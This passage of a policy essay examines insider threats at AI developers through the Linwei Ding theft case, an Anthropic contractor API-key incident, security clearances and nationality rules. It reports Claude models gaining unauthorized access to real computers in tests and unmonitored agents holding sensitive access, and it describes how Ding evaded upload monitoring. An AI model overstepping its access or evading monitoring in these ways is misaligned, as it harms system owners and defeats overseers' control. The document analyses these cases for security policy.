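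By then he had begun to upload the documents. He copied text and screenshots from them into the Notes app on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded these to a personal Google account. Between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 files. Prosecutors told the jury that the copying and uploading took 18 months in all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. They did not include model weights.

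A feed would have failed here too. The programs came from Apple and Google, and the destination was Google's own storage service.

Google's software for monitoring uploads missed the files because Ding's method removed the details the software checked for. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that copying and pasting stripped out details such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. Google's witnesses also stressed the volume of activity the software recorded, which was six million uploads and downloads a day, or about 2.1 billion during the period of Ding's uploads. His files were roughly one in two million of those events.

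That average makes Ding look harder to detect than he was. He uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 by the end of the third month. Software that counted each employee's uploads to personal accounts, without checking their contents, might well have flagged him.

Although the case produced no useful indicators, other companies can learn from the attack technique, which was to copy documents into a notes app and export the notes. Any developer can now test whether its own monitoring would catch this. Such warnings require a victim to investigate thoroughly and be willing to explain how it was fooled, and in Google's case it took a trial to make the method public.

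### The badge, the interview and the tip

Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. He later left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan. On November 24, 2023, while still a Google employee, he presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a startup incubator. According to a Zhisuan document, the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

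While Ding was traveling that autumn, an intern scanned his badge at his office in California so that he would seem to be at work. Surveillance video showed the badge in use on December 4, 6 and 8, when he was in China. The impossible-location alarm was meant to catch this kind of mismatch, but according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag it. Google didn't need an outside warning to detect it, since it had the badge records and the laptop's network address.

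Google did catch one upload. On December 2 Ding sent more files, 66 of them by The Wire China's count, to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, and Google's security staff suspected he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him. When an investigator called him on December 8, she or he noticed that the room was very dark. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. He said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and the investigator closed the case.

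Outside information would have made the most difference at this point. MiraclePlus had published an account of Ding's presentation, with a biography, 13 days before the interview. If someone had sent it to the investigator, he would have known that Ding was lying about his plans and would presumably have searched the older logs.

Three weeks later, on or about December 29, someone not identified in the public record told Google about the presentation. Google cut off Ding's access about an hour later, according to The Wire China. It then searched his network history and found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

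Google's systems flagged the last 66 files an engineer stole but missed the thousand before them, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit for detecting the theft.

### From fourteen convictions to seven

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the material for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this intent or knowledge and acquitted Ding on the espionage counts, but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google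 engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Judge Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria did find that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

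On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

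The acquittal means that, as far as anyone has proved, Ding stole on his own initiative. This matters for the contractor model because, if no foreign government was directing him, the NSA could have read everything China's intelligence services wrote and perhaps never have seen his name.

It is also unclear how much harm he did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone, and a defense expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet he got away with it for more than a year and a half, even though he advertised his Google experience from a stage, which isn't very reassuring about Google. An insider trained by an intelligence service would at least have avoided that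 publicity.

Companies that work for the government have the same problem. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole trade secrets from a Southern California company. The technology was designed to detect nuclear missile launches, track hypersonic missiles and help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong received 46 months in prison, almost four times Ding's sentence.

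### The vendors' workers who reached Mythos Preview

Developers pay many people to rate and correct their models' answers, and most of these people work for outside companies called data-labeling vendors. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that some of these workers were using its models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes what Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. A few workers had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a long password that a program uses to send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable.

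The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. During that time the model ran without the filters that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco) describes what may be the same incident and reports that Anthropic had no evidence that it spread beyond the vendor's system.

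As with Ding, the company learned the important fact from an outsider. The requests carried a valid key, so a list of malicious addresses would not have helped. Sharing information about vendors might have, because developers often hire the same ones. If OpenAI had caught workers at one of those vendors misusing a key, Anthropic would have wanted to know the vendor's name, how the flaw worked, and perhaps the workers' names. Sharing the workers' names would raise privacy problems, especially if the suspicion was wrong.

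The same report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses for human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, far more than in the first disclosure, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

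The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable of the weapon-makers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic says such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026. If just one in 10,000 of the 50,000 meant harm, that would be five people.

Anthropic then had a model search all the messages from those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody seriously misused the models. But the review covered only what people typed into them, so it could have missed a patient insider at a vendor who was just looking for a way to gain further access.

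### AI agents inside the company

Software now has insider access too. Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, according to The Next Web. An agent that writes code needs permission to read files and run programs. If it misuses those permissions, its actions appear in the logs as activity from a valid account, much as Ding's did.

The published incidents mostly concern agents that broke into other people's systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computers. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic has since conceded that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.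 According to thezvi's list of its contents, Anthropic's August risk report also includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which is closer to the insider problem. None of these agents is known to have stolen weights.

Threat sharing works better for AI agents than for people because copies of the same model run in thousands of places and tend to make similar mistakes, whereas Ding's habits revealed nothing about the next thief. thezvi notes that Anthropic had run a test in which the model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and noticed the three break-ins only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Like the radar company, Anthropic searched its own logs after hearing about somebody else's incident, and no government program was involved.

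### Whom Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's claims about the security of its weights do not cover every insider. The 2025 safety report sorts insiders into "basic" and "sophisticated", which are slightly misleading labels because they describe access rather than skill. Basic insiders have no access to the systems that process model weights, while sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request it for a limited time. An engineer with no hacking skill therefore counts as sophisticated if she can request temporary access to a server that runs the model.

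Anthropic said it would put strong controls in place against basic insiders, but the standard it claimed to meet excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The August 2026 risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders. The exclusion therefore leaves out the people best placed to steal the weights and the government most likely to ask them to do so.

Critics object that the excluded group may be much larger than readers would guess. It could include staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models, and those companies' interests differ from Anthropic's. One critic put the number at hundreds, then allowed that it might be only tens, depending on who at those companies has authorized access. The reply is that the standard does include partner companies' staff who can touch the machines but have no authorized access to weights, and that Anthropic would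 still treat a theft by an excluded person as a security incident. Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle how many outsiders are authorized, a number Anthropic could disclose.

Although the standard excludes these people, Anthropic's two-person rule for access to weights still applies to its employees. How much the rule helps depends on the second person. Suppose 500 people can request access, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year and trying once to take the weights. The table shows the chance that at least one of them gets access.

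| Second approval | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| None required | 39 percent |
| Required, but one approver in five agrees without checking | 10 percent |
| Required, and only another compromised person would agree | 1 in 2,000 |

The numbers are assumptions, but they suggest that careless approval is a bigger danger than conspiracy. Ding's intern scanned his badge as a favor and testified that he had not told her he was in China to raise money. She also said that colleagues quite often scanned badges for one another after Google required employees to return to the office. An approver who trusts a colleague might approve that colleague's request just as readily.

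### What contractors must do about insiders

The voluntary exchange of indicators has very little to do with insiders. The Pentagon deals with them through separate rules, which apply to contractors that hold classified information and are in Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. These contractors must:

- **Name a senior official** who runs the insider threat program. This must be an employee and a U.S. citizen, with a clearance as high as the company's own.
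- **Train people.** Staff who run the program learn counterintelligence basics and the privacy law that limits them. Everyone with a clearance learns how foreign services recruit and what to report, before getting access to secrets and every year afterward.
- **Monitor** what users do on classified computer systems.
- **Gather and report** information that suggests an insider threat, including adverse information about cleared employees and suspicious contacts. Suspected espionage goes to the FBI.

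The government itself investigates each person who needs a clearance, decides whether to grant it, and then keeps checking criminal, financial and other records automatically. People with clearances must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts.

The actuator firm holds no classified information, so it is exempt from nearly all of this. Under the federal standard for controlled information, it must still screen people before they see the drawings and train staff to recognize the signs of an insider threat. The government does not run background investigations on its engineers. An AI developer that joined the contractor model on the same terms would also get the indicators without the insider program, even though insiders may be its larger problem, at least for algorithmic secrets.

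The duty to bring information together is the part of the rules that best fits the Ding case. One group at Google might know about a trip, another about badges and a third about uploads. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they look suspicious. But Google already collected its access records in one database, had both software and people examining them, and still missed him. A rule that requires a company to hold the right records won't be enough unless someone also checks them for the right signs.

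### Cleared people who leaked

Vetting has a mixed record. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was selling the CIA's secrets to Moscow. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took NSA documents in 2013. Harold Martin, another cleared NSA contractor, took classified material home for about two decades. Prosecutors estimated that the devices agents found on his property in 2016 held at least 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was classified. That is fifty times the size of a one-terabyte model, and limits on network traffic would not stop an insider from carrying drives out of the building.

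Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group. His superiors had cautioned him in the autumn of 2022 about looking at intelligence he didn't need. Air Force investigators later found that some members of his unit had deliberately reported less than they knew. The vetting system included a clearance decision and a duty to report, and people had seen the warning signs, but the FBI arrested him only after the documents had spread across the internet.

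These cases show that vetting sometimes fails, but not how often it works. Around four million people are eligible for access to classified information, and only a handful are publicly exposed each year for betraying it. Some would-be spies surely fail the investigation and others never apply, but nobody knows how many, or how many spies the government hasn't found.

The record suggests that vetting should work best against planted applicants and worst against people who change after they are hired. An investigator can find a false identity, hidden debts or an undeclared relationship with a foreign official. When Google hired Ding in 2019, he had a master's degree from an American university and years of experience at two American chip companies. His first known contact with the recruiter came 15 months after he started, so even the most careful check at hiring would probably have passed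 him. Repeated checks might have done better, but only if someone had reported his second job, which he was lying about to everyone who asked.

### Where the government could help

When a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee, the most useful thing a government agency at home can give the company is a person's name. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a Chinese university and then began asking him for technical details about jet engines. The FBI worked with GE and the engineer, who sent Xu harmless material and agreed to meet him in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, and a court in Ohio later sentenced him to 20 years. GE lost almost nothing. It probably could not have managed this by itself, and a list of malicious domains would not have helped.

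AI developers could use the same kind of help. According to The Next Web, the White House has committed, in the context of distillation, to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and this might include such help. An agency that already tells a developer about fraudulent accounts could also tell it that a foreign intelligence service has been asking about one of its researchers. Such tips will be rare, as warnings of a planned break-in are.

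Counterintelligence briefings are much easier to provide because they can be unclassified and the same briefing can serve every company. An honest employee who has heard how recruiters work may notice when a consulting offer turns into questions about internal documents. The FBI has warned for years about Chinese talent programs, which offer money and laboratory space to people who bring their research to China. Ding applied to one in Shanghai in late 2023. A briefing probably wouldn't have changed his mind, but it might have led his intern to ask why Ding needed his badge scanned.

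Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 also mentions help with vetting personnel. A developer can check an applicant's degree, criminal record and references, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's name. The government could search them and return a simple answer. It could also do this for data-labeling vendors, whose checks have been the weakest.

The danger of having an agency check a developer's researchers is that it could wrongly flag someone who has no way to challenge the result. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022, included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin, according to The Wire China. Those academics could answer the charges in court, but a researcher who loses a job offer because of a secret file may never learn why. Before an agency can check anyone, the developer also has to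 give it a list of staff, many of whom are not American.

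## Commercial and international staff

Only American citizens can hold an ordinary security clearance, so many people at an AI developer could not lawfully read a classified warning. The analogy's fourth premise is that developers employ people with whom the government may share what it knows, and that those people can act on it inside a commercial company with staff from all over the world.

### Who can hold a clearance

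A personal clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information up to a given level, usually Secret or Top Secret. People can't apply on their own. An agency, or a company that does classified work, has to sponsor them and show that the job requires a clearance. The applicant provides personal information, including past addresses, debts and relatives abroad. Investigators check the answers, and an official decides whether to grant the clearance. Access to much of what the NSA intercepts requires a further approval on top of a Top Secret clearance.

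Only American citizens can qualify for a clearance, which rules out an engineer who has lived in California for twenty years on a green card. An engineer born in Shanghai who has become a citizen can qualify, though relatives in China may delay or prevent approval. The contractor rules have one narrow exception, called a limited access authorization. The government can give it to a non-citizen whose rare skills a particular contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. It covers nothing above Secret and generally excludes intelligence information, so it would hardly ever cover a warning from the NSA.

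Contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The Top Secret figure includes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives only 60 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret, but it counts the investigation alone and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. It also reports that the backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found errors in the official timing data.

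If a developer had nominated an engineer for a Top Secret clearance on October 3, the section 4(c) deadline, an average wait would end in June 2027. An interim clearance, based on partial checks, can come much sooner but doesn't give access to everything.

Hiring someone who already has a clearance is quicker. The council reports that accepting a person vetted elsewhere takes about two days within the Department of War. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, that an FBI veteran runs its corporate security, and that Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. People with these backgrounds know how to read an intelligence report, and some may still have clearances, but they are less likely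 to know which accounts can reach the servers that hold the weights.

The government, for its part, is short of AI experts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that hiring and clearance routes are too slow to bring outside AI experts into government during a crisis. The White House memorandum orders a reserve of such experts. Some members would presumably be developers' own engineers, who could also receive warnings if agencies cleared them in advance. The memorandum doesn't mention using the reserve this way.

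### The company's own clearance and its foreign owners

Before its staff can work with classified material, a company needs a facility clearance. To get one, it must have a sponsor, be organized under American law, and obtain clearances for its most senior managers. The government also reviews whether foreigners own, control or influence the company enough to put secrets at risk. The company must state on a questionnaire, among other things, whether any foreign person owns 5 percent or more of its shares, whether non-citizens sit on its board, and whether 30 percent or more of its revenue comes from abroad.

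The actuator firm, which has one American owner and sells to an American prime contractor, can answer no to every question. An AI developer that sells subscriptions worldwide probably can't. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

A company that answers yes more often enters negotiations than is refused. It may only have to pass a board resolution that denies a foreign shareholder access to secrets. If the foreign stake is larger, it may have to appoint American directors with security clearances, or let American citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems, a major Pentagon supplier, has long worked under an agreement of this kind.

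Another common solution is to put the classified work into a subsidiary and formally exclude the parent company from it. That suits a contractor building a classified radar, because the radar is in the subsidiary. But an AI developer's weights and the engineers who look after them would still be in the parent company, where nobody could read the classified warnings.

The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for selected people at companies that run power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure, even if the company has no classified contract. These people read classified material in government offices, so the company doesn't need a secure room. This would suit developers better than the full contractor procedure, but it would cover only a few people.

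### One warning, three readers and eleven engineers

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign intelligence service will use a particular administrator's account at a rented data center within ten days. The developer has three people with the right clearance: its head of security, a lawyer and a former FBI investigator. The head of security drives to a federal building, leaves her phone outside a secure room, reads the report and returns to the office without a copy.

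Eleven engineers run the systems she needs to change. None has a clearance, and four aren't citizens. She can tell them to close the account, since companies close accounts for many reasons. But the NSA has to agree first, because closing it that day might reveal to the foreign intelligence service that somebody has read its messages. They agree to call the closure a routine access review.

Engineers who don't know the details of the threat treat disabling an administrator's account as routine work. One might leave it until Monday, or restore the account when the data center complains that it can't make repairs. Someone on the team may know that the administrator has a second account for emergencies, but the head of security doesn't, and she can't describe the threat in enough detail to prompt anyone to mention it. If the second account becomes active at three in the morning in California,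 the engineer on duty may be in Dublin.

The executive order on classified information lets an agency head share such information with uncleared people in an emergency, when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The imminent theft of a frontier model might qualify, but relying on that would be risky.

A better solution is to get security clearances for some of the engineers. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one cleared person on duty at all times takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for vacations. Covering three jobs (a security analyst, a cloud administrator and someone who runs the weights servers) therefore takes about fifteen people. A company with thousands of employees can find fifteen citizens, but the average wait for a clearance is eight months, so it should nominate them that long before a warning arrives.

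### What a tear-line loses

Intelligence agencies often write a less sensitive version of a report for people without the clearance to read the full version. They call it a tear-line, because it used to be printed below a line where the reader could tear the page. The tip about the administrator's account might exist in three versions.

| Version | What it contains | What the eleven engineers can do with it |
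|---|---|---|
| Full report | The account, the site, the dates and the intercepted message | Nothing, because they may not read it |
| Detailed tear-line | The account and the site | Close the account, search its history and look for related ones |
| Cautious tear-line | State hackers' interest in administrators' accounts at AI data centers | Review hundreds of accounts, with no particular reason to hurry |

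The agency mainly wants to hide how it learned of a threat, and it can often do that while still telling the engineers what they need to look for. If the secret report contains a malicious domain that any victim might have noticed, the NSA can release the domain and reveal very little about its source. But if only four people in the foreign service knew which account the service would use, naming the account would help identify the source, so the agency will want to remove the one detail that would have stopped the theft.

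The tear-line's readers also can't judge how reliable it is. An intercepted order and a secondhand rumor may lead to the same cautious sentence, and the difference matters to a manager deciding whether to take a data center offline. The agency then has to write and approve the releasable version, which may take longer than the three hours it took the ShinyHunters hackers to take over a victim's cloud systems.

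CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share, but notes that agencies can still teach companies what they have learned from running secure facilities. This teaching requires no clearance and can reach every engineer. It would have helped the eleven engineers design better accounts a year earlier, but it would not have helped them find the compromised one.

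The few people with clearances are the right audience for warnings that call for an executive decision. If the NSA believes that a foreign intelligence service has made a developer's unreleased models a priority target, the chief executive has to decide whether to delay a product or stop renting from a poorly secured data center. Executives can decide this after a classified briefing without explaining every detail to their staff.

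### How many of the researchers are foreign

No major developer publishes the citizenship of its technical staff. The available figures measure other things and vary widely. The broadest come from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, from Lawfare, and from the Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). The Economist counted degrees in March 2026, and He and Eckhardt of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, estimated the number of workers on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled staff.

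| Figure | Group measured | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent born or educated abroad | Leading AI researchers in the United States, mostly late in their careers or retired | CSET |
| About 70 percent born abroad | Silicon Valley tech workers with college degrees | Lawfare |
| Nearly half not citizens | New PhDs in AI-related fields at American universities | White House |
| About 35 percent with a first degree from China, and as many with one from the United States | Authors at American institutions in a sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, in December 2025 | The Economist |
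| 15 percent with any degree from China | 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff | The Economist |
| 4.3 percent on H-1B visas | The whole American AI workforce | He and Eckhardt |

The 70 percent figures include people who became citizens decades ago and can hold clearances. The 4.3 percent figure leaves out green-card holders, who cannot hold clearances. The figure for GPT-5 would count an American who earned a master's degree in Beijing but miss a French citizen who studied in Paris.

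The conference figures at least allow a comparison over time. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 27 percent of authors at American institutions in 2019 had a first degree from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 38 percent for 2022. The Economist's 35 percent for 2025 suggests that the rise has stopped, though the samples differ. The Economist warns that researchers at the most secretive developers publish less, so conference papers may be a poor guide to who works there.

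Information on individual companies is fragmentary. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. The government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all eleven new researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China. But these were star recruits, so their backgrounds aren't evidence about the staff who run Meta's servers.

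If, as a guess, 40 percent of a developer's engineers are not citizens, a manager who picks five engineers without considering citizenship has about an 8 percent chance (0.6⁵) of picking only citizens. If 20 percent are not citizens, the chance is 33 percent. A team that can receive classified warnings is therefore unlikely to form by accident, so the developer has to build one deliberately.

### Google DeepMind in London

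Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept its headquarters in London. In 2023 it merged the company with Google Brain, a research group based largely in California, so the people who build its Gemini models work in both Britain and the United States. Under American export law, a British researcher at DeepMind's London headquarters is a foreign person. If the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had gone to Google and named Gemini, much of the London staff would have needed a license to use a model they had helped to make.

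An American facility clearance doesn't cover an office in London, and a British citizen can't hold an American clearance. If the NSA learned of a plan to break into DeepMind's London network, it could brief Google's cleared staff in California, but they couldn't share the classified details with uncleared colleagues in London.

The British government could be better placed to warn DeepMind's staff. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, still exchange intercepted communications, as American and British codebreakers have done since the 1940s. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre warns British organizations about intruders, partly through a free service called Early Warning. Britain can vet DeepMind's staff under its own rules. At the ordinary level for secret work, those rules depend more on how long a person has lived in the country than on citizenship. MI5, the domestic security service,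 can brief researchers about foreign recruiters. In October 2023 the heads of MI5 and its American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts met in California, warned jointly about Chinese theft of technology, and issued common advice to start-ups.

The main obstacle is that the agency that collects intelligence controls who receives it. GCHQ can't pass an American report to DeepMind without the NSA's consent, and each request takes time. NSPM-11 does little to resolve this. Section 4(c) covers "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", which might or might not include a model that an American company develops in London. Section 4(e) calls for a State Department strategy to share intelligence findings with allies, but those findings concern foreign AI that threatens the United States, not break-ins at allied developers. A developer such as Mistral, in Paris, would depend mainly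 on its own government.

### The case for restricting work by nationality

Some people would bar foreigners from sensitive work altogether. In January 2026 eleven senators urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from America's national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026). They argued that vetting is not enough, because Chinese law can force citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing pressures its citizens abroad. Advocacy groups make a similar case about private companies, including OpenAI and Google, in Casiano's *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (2026).

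An honest engineer whose parents live in Chengdu can face a threat that an engineer from Ohio doesn't, and no background check can predict it. This is a stronger argument than claiming that Chinese researchers are disloyal.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI over a recording device hidden in a conference room. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or said whether he acted for a government. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the *Washington Post*'s account of the argument that followed. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, said the industry should concentrate on hiring citizens. In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer had told a court that the department's concerns about Anthropic included its reliance on staff with ties to China.

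Nationality rules would have excluded only some of the people in the known cases. A ban on Chinese citizens would have kept Linwei Ding out of Google's chip work, but it would not have covered the Saudi employee. Chenguang Gong, who stole missile-detection technology, held both American and Chinese citizenship. Aldrich Ames, Edward Snowden, Harold Martin and Jack Teixeira were all Americans.

A ban on employing Chinese citizens wouldn't be very effective even if they posed a much higher risk than other employees. Suppose a developer has 300 Chinese citizens, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of stealing secrets in a given year, and 2,700 other employees, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance. The Chinese citizens account for 0.06 expected thefts a year and everyone else for 0.054. A ban would remove a little over half of the risk, but the developer would lose 300 researchers, and a foreign service that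 still wanted the secrets would turn to other employees.

### What the law allows

A developer can't simply adopt a citizens-only policy. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids most employers to reject refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had used export rules to justify demanding unnecessary documents from green-card holders.

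The exception covers jobs that require a clearance, but probably not a voluntary partnership, because section 4(c) doesn't require companies to do anything. If a developer barred Chinese-born engineers from a project just to please the NSA, those engineers could sue, including those who are citizens.

Export law sometimes requires companies to consider nationality. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Exceptions cover citizens of many partner countries, but Chinese citizens need a license, with a separate application for each person. The government's policy is to refuse Chinese citizens licenses for weapons technology covered by the stricter arms rules.

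Contractors handle this with a technology control plan, which sets out who may enter which rooms, open which files and join which projects. The article proposes that AI developers adopt such plans, with light checks for most staff and much heavier ones for the few who can move weights or switch off a model's safeguards. A contractor can log who opened a controlled drawing, but an unreleased model might produce controlled weapons information in answer to a question, without anyone opening a file. The developer would have to adapt the plan to record what employees ask the model and what it answers.

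That approach seems better than a ban, since it covers a person's contacts and access as well as their citizenship. Just Security cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

### Who would leave

A ban would quickly affect employers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. The United States therefore has far more to lose than China from a break in ties.

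Most of these researchers stay in America. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Newer graduates are more likely to return to China. Among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China and a graduate degree from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, according to The Economist.

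Supporters of restrictions can point to Yang Zhilin, one of those ten. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China, and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which American agencies now accuse of distilling American models. But Yang got much of his training at a university, where a rule for AI developers would not have applied to him. The core team behind DeepSeek's R1 had no foreign degrees, so keeping Chinese researchers out of American companies would not have prevented that model.

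Restrictions can also lead foreign staff to take their knowledge home. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government kept him under surveillance for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile program. Similarly, if a developer suddenly shuts an engineer out of her own project, she has a grievance and possibly an expiring visa, and she takes the project's methods with her if she leaves.

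Some staff leave over much less than a ban. Metz and Tan report that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, moved from Anthropic to Google in 2025 partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. By December 2021, reporters at *MIT Technology Review* had counted 77 cases. Nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, partly because many were in China and out of reach.

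The initiative's cases went best when agents followed a particular theft, as with Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who tried to get jet engine secrets from GE Aviation. Cases charging academics with failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions went worst. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, after an FBI agent admitted at trial to giving others false information about him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, and the department closed the initiative the next month. The official in charge said he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that the program had created a harmful appearance of it.

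In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. Their figure of 87 researchers out of 100 suggests that this didn't drive out most established AI researchers. The damage to security may be harder to see. The FBI caught Xu with the help of the engineer he was trying to recruit, but an engineer at an AI developer who gets a suspicious job offer from China may well not report it if they expect to become the suspect.

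### Dividing the work

Defense contractors also employ people who have no clearance or are not citizens. The companies still receive warnings and guard secrets because they divide the work. A prime contractor gives the firm making a missile's fin actuators a specification for the fin's movement, weight and electrical connector, but not the guidance software. A machinist at that firm sees only the drawing of one shaft. If the firm also makes parts for crop sprayers, a foreign engineer can work on those in another room without access to the missile folder.

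AI developers have begun to do something similar. Constantin reports that OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" that keep some projects apart, and that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter. Even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Developers can also restrict access to the weights fairly well, since most employees can use a model without access to the file.

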